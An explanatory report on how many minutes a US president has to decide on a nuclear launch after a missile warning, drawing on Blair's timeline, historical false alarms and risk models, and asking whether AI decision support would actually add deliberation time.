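# AI and nuclear decision time: how many minutes it could save, and whether other measures could win the same time

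## What is nuclear decision time, and who has it?

Nuclear decision time is the time a national leader has to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The phrase usually refers to a situation in which satellites and radars show incoming missiles and the leader must choose whether to fire back before they land. In the United States, the president alone makes that choice and might have less than ten minutes to do so. In 2018, Congress ordered a study of ways to lengthen this time. The result was *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre.

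More recently, US military leaders have turned to artificial intelligence. General Anthony Cotton, former head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short briefing for members of Congress. The hope is that AI will sort warning data and prepare options sooner, leaving the president more time to think. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the summary of a workshop for 30 specialists, lists such claims among assumptions that nobody has yet tested against other ways of getting the same benefit.

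### The president and the system around the president

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the network that links the warning sensors to the launch crews. It includes the people, equipment and procedures that let a president make an informed decision and get an order through to the forces. It has grown piece by piece since the 1950s and now has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

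*The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists the five functions that the Pentagon assigns to NC3. Situation monitoring means collecting and assessing information about friendly and enemy forces. Planning means preparing options for using nuclear weapons. Decision-making covers the review and consultation that take place once leaders consider using or moving the weapons. Force direction sends the resulting orders to the crews, including any order to stop, and guards against unauthorised launches. Force management keeps weapons and crews ready through training, deployment and maintenance.

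All of this has to meet a requirement that officials call "always/never". A presidential order must always get through, even after nuclear explosions have damaged the network, and a weapon must never go off by accident or without that order. The two demands conflict in missile warning, among other places, because each check that makes a mistaken launch less likely also takes time. Infrared satellites detect a launch within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars track the missile later in its flight. Staff look for agreement between two sources that work on different physical principles, since a fault that causes a false reading from an infrared sensor is unlikely to cause one from a radar at the same moment. Analysts then weigh the data against the international situation, and a conference of officials makes the attack assessment, which is a judgement of whether the attack is real, how large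 it is and what its targets are.

The president alone can order a nuclear strike, a power that comes with the office of commander in chief. According to a separate Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority, the president needs no agreement from Congress or military leaders, and neither can overrule the order. If NC3 staff detected an attack, the defense secretary and senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, would hold an emergency conference with the president to describe the possible attack and set out the options. General Mark Milley, then the chairman, told Congress in 2021 that he was part of the "chain of communication" for a launch but not the "chain of command". A military aide who stays close to the president carries a satchel that reportedly contains war plans. To order a strike, the president chooses a plan, proves his identity with codes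 from a card he carries, and sends the order to the Pentagon and STRATCOM. Officers may follow only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

So the decision window, in the sense of time to deliberate, belongs to the president. Analysts, commanders and advisers also make judgements, some of them very hard, but the time they take counts as process time because it passes before the president can begin to deliberate. Some other nuclear-armed states arrange authority differently. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe a single decision-maker in the United States and Russia, and collective bodies under the prime minister in India and Pakistan.

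### Why silo missiles set the clock

American long-range nuclear weapons are carried by intercontinental ballistic missiles in underground silos, ballistic missiles on submarines, and bombers, together called the triad. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, a summary by the Argentine defence university UNDEF of a yearly count in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, lists roughly 1,770 deployed warheads, of which 970 are on submarines, 400 on silo missiles and 300 at bomber bases. The other 100 are tactical bombs.

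The three differ in how likely they are to survive an attack. Submarines on patrol are extremely hard to find. Bombers are based at known airfields, but their crews can fly them away with enough warning. Silo missiles cannot be moved out of danger. Chambers and colleagues name three conditions that together put a president under pressure to use a weapon or lose it: warning that an attack threatens part of the force, no way to move that part to safety, and the means to launch it before the enemy's warheads arrive. In practice, only the silo missiles meet all three conditions.

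How much that deadline matters depends on how much the president needs those missiles. If an attack threatened a small number of silos, hundreds of other silo missiles would remain, along with the submarines and bombers, and Chambers and colleagues see little reason to hurry. The pressure would be high only in a massive attack that looked likely to succeed. Even then, the silo missiles carry less than a quarter of the deployed warheads, though submarines in port and bombers on the ground would also be at risk. Fear that the attack will kill the president or wreck NC3 before an order can get out can also create a deadline, whatever happens to the silos.

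A president who is warned of such an attack and means to retaliate has two broad options. Launch under attack means launching after the warning and before the incoming missiles land. Many authors call this launch on warning, and Chambers and colleagues prefer "employ before destruction". Ride-out means absorbing the attack and deciding on retaliation afterwards, with the forces that survive. Only launch under attack has to be decided and carried out within the missiles' flight time.

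Official US policy is to keep the option to launch under attack but not to rely on it. Chambers and colleagues reported in 2019 that this had been policy across several administrations. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*, the Biden administration confirmed the policy in 2022, reasoning that US forces can withstand a first strike.

From the public record, the position appears to still stand in 2026, though nobody in the Trump administration seems to have restated it explicitly. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators in March that he would not produce a new Nuclear Posture Review, the formal statement of nuclear policy, because he considered the 2018 one sufficient, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026) reported. Chambers and colleagues described the position the year after that review, which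 suggests it has not changed since. The Pentagon is instead conducting a less formal "nuclear strategy review", as the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) explains. In August Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor at STRATCOM, said that declared policy on the conditions for using nuclear weapons would not change. That month the Arms Control Association (2026) described changes concerning limited strikes in regional wars and the requirement to be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, but no change to launch under attack. The review was still under way then, so the position could change.

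The deadline for launching under attack remains even if the country chooses not to rely on that option. As long as a president may launch under attack, NC3 has to be able to deliver a briefing, a decision and an order within the missiles' flight time. Chambers and colleagues confirm that the conference system allows for such a quick decision. Whether the country should give up the option is a separate question about doctrine.

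### Minutes, or hours and days

A president might also feel short of time in situations other than a large attack on the homeland. Chambers and colleagues distinguish "highly constrained" windows, which last minutes, from "constrained" ones, which last hours or a few days.

Their main example of the longer kind is a regional war in which an adversary has used one or a few nuclear weapons, perhaps against a US ally. The adversary might expect the United States to fail to respond, or to respond too late to reverse its gains on the ground. A president would then feel pressure to answer before the military position got worse or allies lost resolve. But no incoming warhead would set a deadline, so the president could wait, choose a conventional response, or ask planners for better options. In a third case, between these two, intelligence suggests that an enemy is about to launch. The president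 might have minutes or hours to destroy those weapons first, and the evidence of intent could be thin.

A president with only minutes to decide would most likely hold a call and choose from plans that STRATCOM had prepared in advance. With days, the National Security Council can meet, commanders can adapt a plan to the president's guidance, and assessment and planning can go through several rounds. A tool that saves two minutes of processing might matter a great deal in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

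Chambers and colleagues judge nuclear use in a regional conflict to be the most likely of these extreme cases. They judge a disarming attack on the United States, the scenario that makes decision time urgent, to be the least likely and the most consequential. They drew on 33 interviews with current and former officials and other experts, a workshop and two table-top exercises, and they call many of their conclusions subjective.

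### Two meanings of "faster"

Talk of "faster decisions" runs together two things: a process that takes fewer minutes, and a leader who has more of them. In the large-attack case, simple subtraction connects the two. Call the time from the enemy's launch to the moment when the silos would be hit *T*. Call the process time *P*: everything that machines and staff need for detection, assessment, conferencing and briefing, plus the time they need after the decision to transmit the order and launch. The decision window *W* is what remains:

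*W* = *T* − *P*

Suppose, purely for illustration, that *T* is 30 minutes and *P* is 21, which leaves the president nine minutes. If AI cuts *P* by three minutes, the president has 12.

That works only if the president gets to use the three minutes to think. He may instead feel that a quick briefing calls for a quick answer, and decide after six minutes because the system seems ready and everyone on the call is waiting. The order then goes out earlier, and the president has thought for less time than before. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop worried that AI analysis could encourage quicker decisions in this way and so shorten the time it was supposed to lengthen. Their concern came from discussion rather than an experiment, but the subtraction does not rule it out.

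Making a decision faster is easily confused with having more time to make it. The same workshop summary lists "reduced decision time" as an assumed benefit of AI in one place and the wish to "enhance" decision time as an objective in another. Saltini and colleagues write that STRATCOM sees AI as a way to preserve a strategic edge through quicker decisions, which sounds more like a wish for speed itself than for more time to think. There is a real case for such speed in a regional war, because an adversary who expects a prompt response has less reason to gamble on a slow one. But this benefit is separate from a longer decision window, and each needs its own evidence.

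Chambers and colleagues list four kinds of remedy for time pressure, some of which have nothing to do with speed. A government can gain more time to gather information and deliberate, make better use of the time it has, reduce the perceived need to decide quickly, or remove the option of deciding quickly. They advise against the last. Cutting process time is a remedy of the first kind, and displaying the situation more clearly is one of the second. They treat relief from time pressure as a means to better decisions by the president.

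### What "AI" covers

US policy keeps a human in the decision. Congress wrote into the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* notes that the Trump administration promised in May 2026 to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases. The American debate about time is therefore mostly about decision support, meaning tools that gather, assess or present information and options for the people who decide. These tools can use very different technologies.

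Rule-based automation follows instructions that programmers wrote in advance, such as raising an alert if sensor readings meet certain conditions. The same input always produces the same output, so engineers can trace why an alarm went off. Mishra and Reiner (2025) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that missile-warning systems already use rule-based AI to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators to validate.

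Machine learning finds patterns in data. Developers give the program many examples, and it adjusts its internal settings until its answers fit them. Deep learning, the most powerful branch, uses networks of many layers and is good at recognising objects in images and signals in noise. Machine learning's answers are harder to trace than those of a program that follows written rules, and they depend heavily on the examples. Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack to train on, and the workshop participants thought AI was riskiest where the stakes are high and real-world training data are scarce.

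Generative AI, such as ChatGPT or Claude, produces new material such as text or images in response to a request. It could summarise a stack of intelligence reports or draft a list of options in seconds, but it can also state false things just as confidently as true ones. In 2025 the Federation of American Scientists reported that the United States was using rule-based AI in several parts of its nuclear forces and was probably exploring machine learning. It was unclear whether the United States was considering generative AI.

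## Where do the minutes go after a missile warning?

The United States has no official public timetable for responding to a missile attack. Chambers and colleagues warned that an unclassified study could not describe some of the operational details, so outsiders depend largely on people who once worked inside the system. Bruce Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) gives one of the most detailed timelines, but he cites no timed exercises for his figures. Blair served in a Minuteman missile launch centre in the early 1970s and later wanted the United States to give up the option of launching on warning. The National Security Archive (2019), a group that publishes declassified records, calls him the "most persistent and well-informed" critic of that option.

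The timeline starts when Russia launches intercontinental missiles from its own territory. It covers the case in which no missiles come from the sea and the president decides to fire back before the warheads land.

| Minutes after launch | What happens | What sets the length |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | An infrared satellite detects the missiles' hot exhaust and sends the data to warning crews | Physics: the sensor needs a burning engine to look at |
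| 1–4 | Crews at STRATCOM and NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command, report no, medium or high confidence in the threat | Data handling and human judgement, under a three-minute limit |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and dial in advisers | People: finding them and getting them on the line |
| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander describes the threat, the options and their consequences, and recommends a response | People: speaking and listening |
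| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, crews confirm the attack, and computers update the predicted targets | Physics (the radar horizon), then data handling |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates, deliberates and may consult advisers | People, within whatever time the other steps leave |
| 17–17.5 | The president states a choice and proves his identity with codes | People: speaking and checking codes |
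| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room formats the order and sends it to the forces | Data handling |
| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order, set the targets, unlock the missiles and send the launch signals | People and machines following a drill |
| 22–27 | The silo missiles leave | A sequence programmed in advance |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode | Physics: flight time |

The times and events are Blair's. The last column is an inference from his notes and from how the equipment works.

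On these figures, the first warheads could land at minute 27. Ten minutes pass before the president can start to deliberate, and another ten pass between the decision and the last missile's launch, which leaves seven minutes to decide. *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020) repeats the timeline with small changes and gives the president "roughly six minutes". Ronald Reagan used the same figure when he complained about the pressure.

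The end of the window is less fixed than it appears in the table. The first missile would launch about five minutes after the decision and the last about ten minutes after. A president who decided at minute 20 would launch some missiles before the first explosions but risk losing the rest. If only the first few had to escape, the window would lengthen to about 12 minutes.

### What sets the pace

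Everything else has to fit within the missile's flight time of about 30 minutes. Physics also determines when sensors can detect the missile. Its engines burn for four to seven minutes, and a satellite can spot them about a minute after launch. A ground radar can't detect the missile until it climbs above the radar's horizon.

In the early 1960s, before the United States had warning satellites, its radars gave about 15 minutes' notice, according to the National Security Archive. That fits the later end of Blair's range for radar detection. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a senator in 1961 that 15 minutes was enough to assess the warning, hold a conference, send an order and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. Blair thinks launch on warning became feasible only in the early 1970s, when satellites nearly doubled the notice.

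In Blair's account, the president is on the line and has a recommendation before radar detects anything. Radar confirmation arrives sometime in the first five of his seven minutes. If it comes as late as minute 15, he has two minutes left to weigh an attack that two kinds of sensor have confirmed.

Chambers and colleagues describe a different order, in which a signal has to pass the two-sensor test before staff treat it as a viable threat, and the president considers his options once the assessment is complete. They give no times, so it is hard to tell how much the two accounts conflict. If staff waited for the radars to confirm the attack before briefing the president, he would have between one and six minutes, based on Blair's other figures.

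Reaching people takes five minutes, the longest step before the president can deliberate. The Pentagon's command centre may first ask the defense secretary for permission to notify the president, or it may go straight to the military aide who carries the satchel. The head of STRATCOM might also ring the president's mobile phone directly. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs and about ten other senior people should join the call, but Blair notes that they sometimes fail to join in time, both in exercises and in real events. Those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views, so some of the five minutes may be spent waiting for people the president does not consult.

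Data handling takes less time. Warning crews have three minutes to report how confident they are in the warning, and Blair writes that crews who took eight minutes to assess two Cold War false alarms lost their jobs. The war room then has about two minutes to format and send the launch order. The order is about half the length of a tweet and contains the chosen option, the launch time, and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons.

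The launch sequence takes five minutes, as long as assembling the conference. Submarine missiles launch later still, between minutes 35 and 40, because the boats have to rise to launch depth and prepare their guidance systems. That delay matters less, since submarines at sea do not have to fire before the Russian warheads arrive.

### Do newer satellites change the timetable?

The Congressional Research Service reported in January 2026 that the Space Force still used infrared satellites from a series it began deploying in 2011. A programme called Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared will eventually replace them, but apparently has not yet done so. An Air Force official described the programme in 2024 as a "bridge" to larger numbers of satellites in low and medium orbits.

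The replacement satellites are late. Breaking Defense's *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025) put that launch no earlier than March 2026. OutRocket's *USSF-57*, an unofficial launch listing, has since shown it as planned for 2027. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2025 that the first launch for the medium-orbit constellation had also slipped, from late 2026 to spring 2027.

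Even when extra infrared satellites are working, they would save little time at the start, because Blair's timeline already has satellites detecting the attack at minute one. Better tracking might show earlier where the missiles are heading, which would help the president choose a response. But the Congressional Research Service still lists the two-sensor rule as current practice, and an extra infrared satellite would probably not count as the second kind of sensor.

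Chambers and colleagues similarly argue that flight time is the limit in a large attack, so even perfect detection would add "only additional seconds or minutes". They suggest that the government could prioritize reducing false alarms instead.

Newer weapons may make the assessment harder. Blair points to missiles and warheads that can change direction in flight, so computers cannot predict where they will land. He reports that George W. Bush and Barack Obama both received real-time notice of ambiguous threats after such launches, and that no president received such notice during the Cold War.

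### Why estimates run from two minutes to twelve

The estimate of less than ten minutes, which the Congressional Research Service attributes to some analysts, includes the briefing. Blair's table gives a consistent figure of eight minutes, also including the briefing.

*Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, a timeline by Jeffrey Lewis for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, leaves the president "at best 2-3 minutes" to decide. Lewis, a nonproliferation specialist at the James Martin Center, stresses how much of the half hour is spent confirming the attack and ruling out a false alarm. Blair's timetable would leave about the same time if the president waited for a late radar confirmation before weighing his options. A 2016 article by Lewis, included in a Congressional Research Service reading list, had put the window at four minutes.

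Larger figures often include more than decision time. *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, by Andrew Brown and Lewis, puts the launch process at two minutes for a silo missile and 12 for a submarine missile. Subtracting those from half an hour leaves 18 to 28 minutes for warning, briefing and decision together. *Prove It Before You Use It*, by Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), makes a similar division, with five minutes for the launch sequence and 25 for everything before it, not just the decision.

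Brown and Lewis also quote a 2012 report by Global Zero, a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, which gave the president "at most twelve minutes". They do not list the steps behind this figure. It matches Blair's timetable if only the first silo missiles need to escape, though this may be a coincidence.

The authors also define launch time differently. Brown and Lewis's two minutes match the time for the crews' work in Blair's table, while Blair's full count runs from the president's decision to the launch of the last missile. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive, estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude "about seven minutes" after the president's decision. That falls between Blair's five minutes for the first missile and ten for the last.

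Six or seven minutes is probably the best estimate, because Blair shows every step that leads to it. The true time could easily be a few minutes shorter or longer, depending on how much confirmation the president wants and how many missiles he is prepared to lose.

### A missile from a submarine near the coast

Missiles from submarines near the American coast could arrive in about half the time, or 10 to 15 minutes by Blair's estimate. If the target is Washington, the president has to give an order before the warhead reaches him, even though the silos are far inland and may be safe for the moment.

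If the missile's flight takes 15 minutes and Blair's other timings hold, the briefing ends at minute 10. It takes about three minutes to verify the president's identity and to format and send the order, which leaves him about two minutes to decide. If the flight takes ten minutes, the warhead lands as the briefing ends.

Some of this could go faster. STRATCOM's headquarters near Omaha could send the order if the Pentagon were out of action, so the president would only have to state his choice and prove his identity. But he might need the same few minutes to leave the building.

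Cruise missiles could give even less warning. Blair thinks stealthy ones launched from submarines would probably reach their targets undetected, so the first sign of an attack could be a nuclear explosion. Chambers and colleagues agree that current radars and satellites are poorly placed to detect cruise missiles. Faster processing cannot help if the sensors have detected nothing.

Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time, and the only one where extra minutes of warning would have much value. With more warning, the president would be more likely to survive and so would feel less pressure to order a strike immediately. If the president died, authority would pass by law to a successor.

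The successor would still need a working network to give orders. Blair expects the command network to collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike. The head of STRATCOM said in 2019 that the network was "ready, reliable, and effective". Chambers and colleagues cite this assurance but warn that the network faces growing threats from cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons.

### Is launch the default?

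Chambers and colleagues think timelines of this kind misrepresent how a president would decide. Their study appeared four months before Blair's table, but they cite an earlier report of his as an example of the usual account, in which a warning arrives, the president is given options and picks one, and the forces carry it out, with everyone hurrying to the next step.

Their own diagram includes a loop in which staff assess the situation, develop options, and revise both as they learn more. The president can order the use of nuclear weapons, wait for more information, or respond in some other way. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, defenders of the present posture also argue that nothing requires a president to launch because of a warning.

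They are right that the timetable is conditional. It gives the latest time each step can happen if the president wants to launch the silo missiles before the warheads land. It doesn't show how likely he is to want that, and if he chooses to ride out the attack, minute 17 is no longer a deadline.

The loop is harder to fit into seven minutes. Blair's table already allows for one pass through it, since radar data arrive and briefers update the president while he deliberates, but there would be little time for another. Chambers and colleagues say the process is most likely to loop when there is less time pressure.

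Analysts also disagree about whether the procedure pushes presidents towards launching. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who in the 1990s described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Chambers and colleagues report that conference scripts have since become more conversational and that training focuses less on a massive attack. But Blair wrote in 2020 that people standing in for the president in exercises still complained that the process pushed them into deciding too early.

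There is very little evidence about how presidents behave under this pressure. Blair has one second-hand story, from a general who said he stood beside Jimmy Carter during an exercise. The general said Carter reacted angrily to a simulated limited Soviet strike and ordered a massive one in return.

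## What is an extra minute worth?

If the warning is false, extra minutes give staff longer to find the error before the president acts on it. If the attack is real, they give him longer to learn what it is aimed at, hear from advisers and choose a response that fits. Chambers and colleagues caution that bad assumptions, groupthink and information overload can also lead to a bad decision, and more time does not necessarily fix those problems.

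*A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) sorts the possible results by whether the attack is real and whether the president orders an immediate launch. Winnefeld is a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD.

| | President launches at once | President does not launch at once |
|---|---|---|
| Attack is real | Retaliation before the warheads land | A failure to respond, if doubt held him back |
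| Attack is not real | A nuclear war started by mistake | A close call |

Winnefeld calls it a disaster either to hold back during a real attack or to launch on a false warning. A president has some chance of recovering from the first mistake because the submarines at sea can still retaliate, provided an order gets through, but he can't call back missiles launched on a false warning. Officials saw this problem before the United States had warning satellites. Burr recounts in *Launch on Warning* (2001) that in 1960 a National Security Council planning board doubted that US doctrine would allow anyone to fire "irrecallable" missiles based on a warning system alone.

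An extra minute prevents a war over a false alarm only if the alarm reaches the president, staff are still unsure about it at the old deadline, they recognize it as false during the added minute, and the president would otherwise have launched. Past false alarms give some evidence about how far up the chain of command false alarms get and how long they last, but almost none about whether a president would launch.

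### How four false alarms ended

In the 1970s and 1980s, US warning staff used three levels of conference call. They held a missile display conference to look into a first sign of a possible launch. If the evidence seemed more serious, they held a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people. A missile attack conference brought in the president.

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo, now declassified in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and silo missiles, had noticed inconsistencies. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and had detected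 none, and the satellites showed no launches. A threat assessment conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts until NORAD later declared itself confident that there was no attack.

By then ten fighters had taken off. The president's emergency command plane also took off, without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

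On 3 June 1980 a NORAD computer sent out false missile counts. Its messages normally reported "000" missiles, but a fault replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Bomber crews started their engines, and a command plane took off in the Pacific. The sensors again showed nothing unusual, and duty officers suspected a false alarm from the start. Even so, the threat conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display, according to an official chronology published by the National Security Archive.

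The fault returned three days later. Strategic Air Command's screens showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed six, and those at the Pentagon's backup centre showed 2,020. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and staff did not escalate beyond a missile display conference. A NORAD chronology, also published by the National Security Archive, appears to show that the conference ended about four minutes after the first false display.

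Engineers blamed a 46-cent chip but could not make it fail again in later tests. They could not reproduce the exact failure of 1979 either. In both years, staff established within minutes that no attack was under way, which is all a president needs to know. Finding out what had gone wrong took much longer.

One of these alarms nearly reached Carter. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was told by phone at three in the morning of 250 Soviet missiles. In a second call, the number rose to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he was told in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 1980. The June alarm lasted much longer, which left more time for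 three phone calls.

The other two alarms happened in Moscow. In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported a handful of missiles coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false. The usual explanation is that the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) treats the episode as roughly equal to an American threat assessment conference that was not escalated further.

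In January 1995, Russian warning crews detected a scientific rocket from Norway that looked at first like a Trident missile from a US submarine. Barrett and colleagues know of no other case in which warning data led an American or Russian leader to explicitly consider an immediate nuclear response. The rocket turned out to be flying away from Russia, and the leaders decided not to launch. The timing of both Moscow alarms is less certain than that of the American ones because it seems to depend largely on what people remembered later.

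These cases suggest that the cause of an alarm affects how long it lasts. When a computer error shows missiles that don't exist, staff can compare the display with the sensors straight away, but after a real rocket launch they have to wait until the rocket's path is clear. A White House memo published by the National Security Archive describes a Soviet test in which one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The threat conference closed after five minutes, once staff knew both missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

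People also have to know what to do with the time. In October 1979 the Pentagon woke Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, with a false report that a submarine had launched a missile off Oregon. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he told Brzezinski that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

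### Does the record show that the system works?

Staff caught every known false US warning before a president had to make a launch decision. Defenders of the system therefore think talk of near misses is exaggerated. An opinion piece in Warrior Maven, a defence publication, cites a 1980 Senate inquiry that found nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. Brown made a similar point to Carter in 1979, saying that people at every level had shown good judgement and that the system let them override a computer's mistakes.

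The military also fixed the specific faults. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's audit office (GAO), NORAD built a separate site for testing software and added error checks to its messages. Brown still warned Carter in 1980 that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert.

Critics reply that the circumstances were lucky. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist cited by the National Security Archive, argues that the same alarms could have been much more dangerous during a serious crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles then. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* warns that several errors may one day coincide in the few minutes available.

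The defenders are right about the American record, but it is a fairly small sample. Barrett and colleagues say that NORAD has not released its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. They also calculate that, after 37 years without an accidental US-Russian nuclear war, the 95% confidence upper limit on the risk would still be 8% a year, though they think the real risk is much lower. The Norwegian rocket shows that a false alarm can reach a leader, even if no American false alarm has.

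Giving the president more time adds nothing if staff always settle false alarms before he joins the call. In Blair's timetable, he joins by minute nine. The 1979 alarm ended after six or eight minutes, so it could have ended just before he would have joined. The June 1980 alarm lasted 32 minutes, longer than a Russian missile's whole flight. It did not reach the president because officers doubted it from the start, but a more convincing fault of the same length might have.

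### Two attempts to measure the risk

*Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) used NORAD's data to estimate that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. The estimate assumes a launch-on-warning posture.

Barrett and colleagues explain that the estimate is for serious alarms that staff have not resolved in time, when a leader might face great pressure to launch. The leader could still wait, so the estimate does not mean that half of such crises would end in nuclear war. Wallace and colleagues also did not estimate how often crises happen.

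A chance of one half may be realistic because minor alarms were common. Between 1977 and 1983, the United States held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year. At the highest rate, a 30-day crisis would contain about 21 of them. If each had a 3% chance of outlasting the deadline, an illustrative figure, the chance of at least one doing so would be 47%.

Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate the yearly risk of an accidental war between the United States and Russia. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that would have to combine to cause a disaster. In their model, false alarms arrive at random, some reach the leader, and the leader launches in some share of those cases. They add another route for crises, when they assume leaders may treat a minor alarm as a sign of attack if staff haven't resolved it in time.

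For that route they use a simple formula:

chance that the alarm is still unresolved = exp(−*w*/*y*)

Here *y* is the average time that staff need to resolve an alarm, and *w* is the decision time, which they count from when the evidence is strong enough to suggest an attack until the last moment for a launch order. *w* therefore seems to include the briefing, which would make it longer than Blair's seven-minute decision window. Their *Appendix and Supplement* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) puts *y* between one and six minutes, most likely 3.5.

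Across 10,000 runs of the calculation, with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, the median chance of accidental war was 0.9% a year, and 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 7%. Under the assumption that leaders would never believe a warning outside a crisis, the median fell to 0.3%.

They also tested the effect of more decision time by supposing that one or both countries kept their submarines far enough away to give the other as much warning of a submarine missile as of a silo missile. The median risk fell from 0.9% to 0.5% a year if one country did this and to 0.3% if both did. But that change adds roughly 10 to 20 minutes, far more than the two or three minutes that faster processing might add.

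Their formula also gives the effect of a smaller gain, such as three minutes. For the United States in a crisis, they put the most likely decision time at 20.25 minutes for a silo missile and 3.25 minutes for a submarine missile. With *y* at 3.5 minutes, 0.3% of silo-missile alarms and 40% of submarine-missile alarms would still be unresolved at the deadline. Three more minutes would reduce those shares to 0.1% and 17%, so on these assumptions extra time helps most when the decision time is shortest.

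The yearly figures are much less reliable than these comparisons. Barrett and colleagues had only one case, the Norwegian rocket, for estimating how often a leader would launch on a false alarm in calm times. They had none for a crisis, so they treated every probability from zero to 100% as equally likely. They also assumed that Russia's warning system works much like the American one and that false-alarm rates from around 1980 still apply. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any single number.

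### What a few more minutes would do

A simplified example shows how much the value of an extra minute depends on the kind of error. Suppose a false alarm has reached the president while staff are still unsure whether it is real. Let *T* be the average time staff need from then on to resolve it, and *t* the length of the decision window. With the same formula as before, the share of such alarms still unresolved when the window closes is exp(−*t*/*T*).

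| Average time to resolve, *T* | 7-minute window | 9-minute window | 12-minute window | One hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 9.7% | 5.0% | 1.8% | Almost none |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 41% | 30% | 0.25% |
| 60 minutes | 89% | 86% | 82% | 37% |

These values of *T* are illustrative, because nobody has measured how long staff would need once a president has joined the call. Three minutes is close to Barrett and colleagues' estimate for minor alarms, and seven minutes is Blair's decision window.

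If *T* is three minutes, each extra minute settles 28% of the alarms that remain. Two extra minutes halve the number still unresolved, and five settle most of them. If *T* is ten minutes, each extra minute settles about 10%. Five extra minutes then settle 20 alarms in every 100, compared with eight when *T* is three minutes, but still leave the president with 30 unexplained. If *T* is an hour, a few extra minutes make little difference.

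Nearly all the ten-minute alarms would be resolved within an hour, but the president would have that long only if he were willing to wait for the impact.

The example is probably too optimistic about the alarms that matter. The formula treats an unresolved alarm as equally likely to be settled in its tenth minute as in its first. But staff will clear up the easy alarms early, so those that reach the president will tend to be hard. Suppose that 90% of false alarms have a *T* of three minutes and 10% have a *T* of ten, and that staff work on them all for ten minutes before the president begins to deliberate. Slow alarms would then make up 53% of those still unresolved. Windows of seven, nine and 12 minutes would leave 31%, 24% and 17% of all the remaining alarms unresolved.

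### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that extra time always brings new, independent evidence. In 1979 the false attack appeared on screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon at once, because all three were receiving the same bad data. Officers caught the error because they could also check the sensors directly. If a fault had affected the sensor data as well, or if software such as an AI system had fed the same mistake into every check, the checks would have agreed, and staff could have spent the extra minutes becoming more confident in a false warning.

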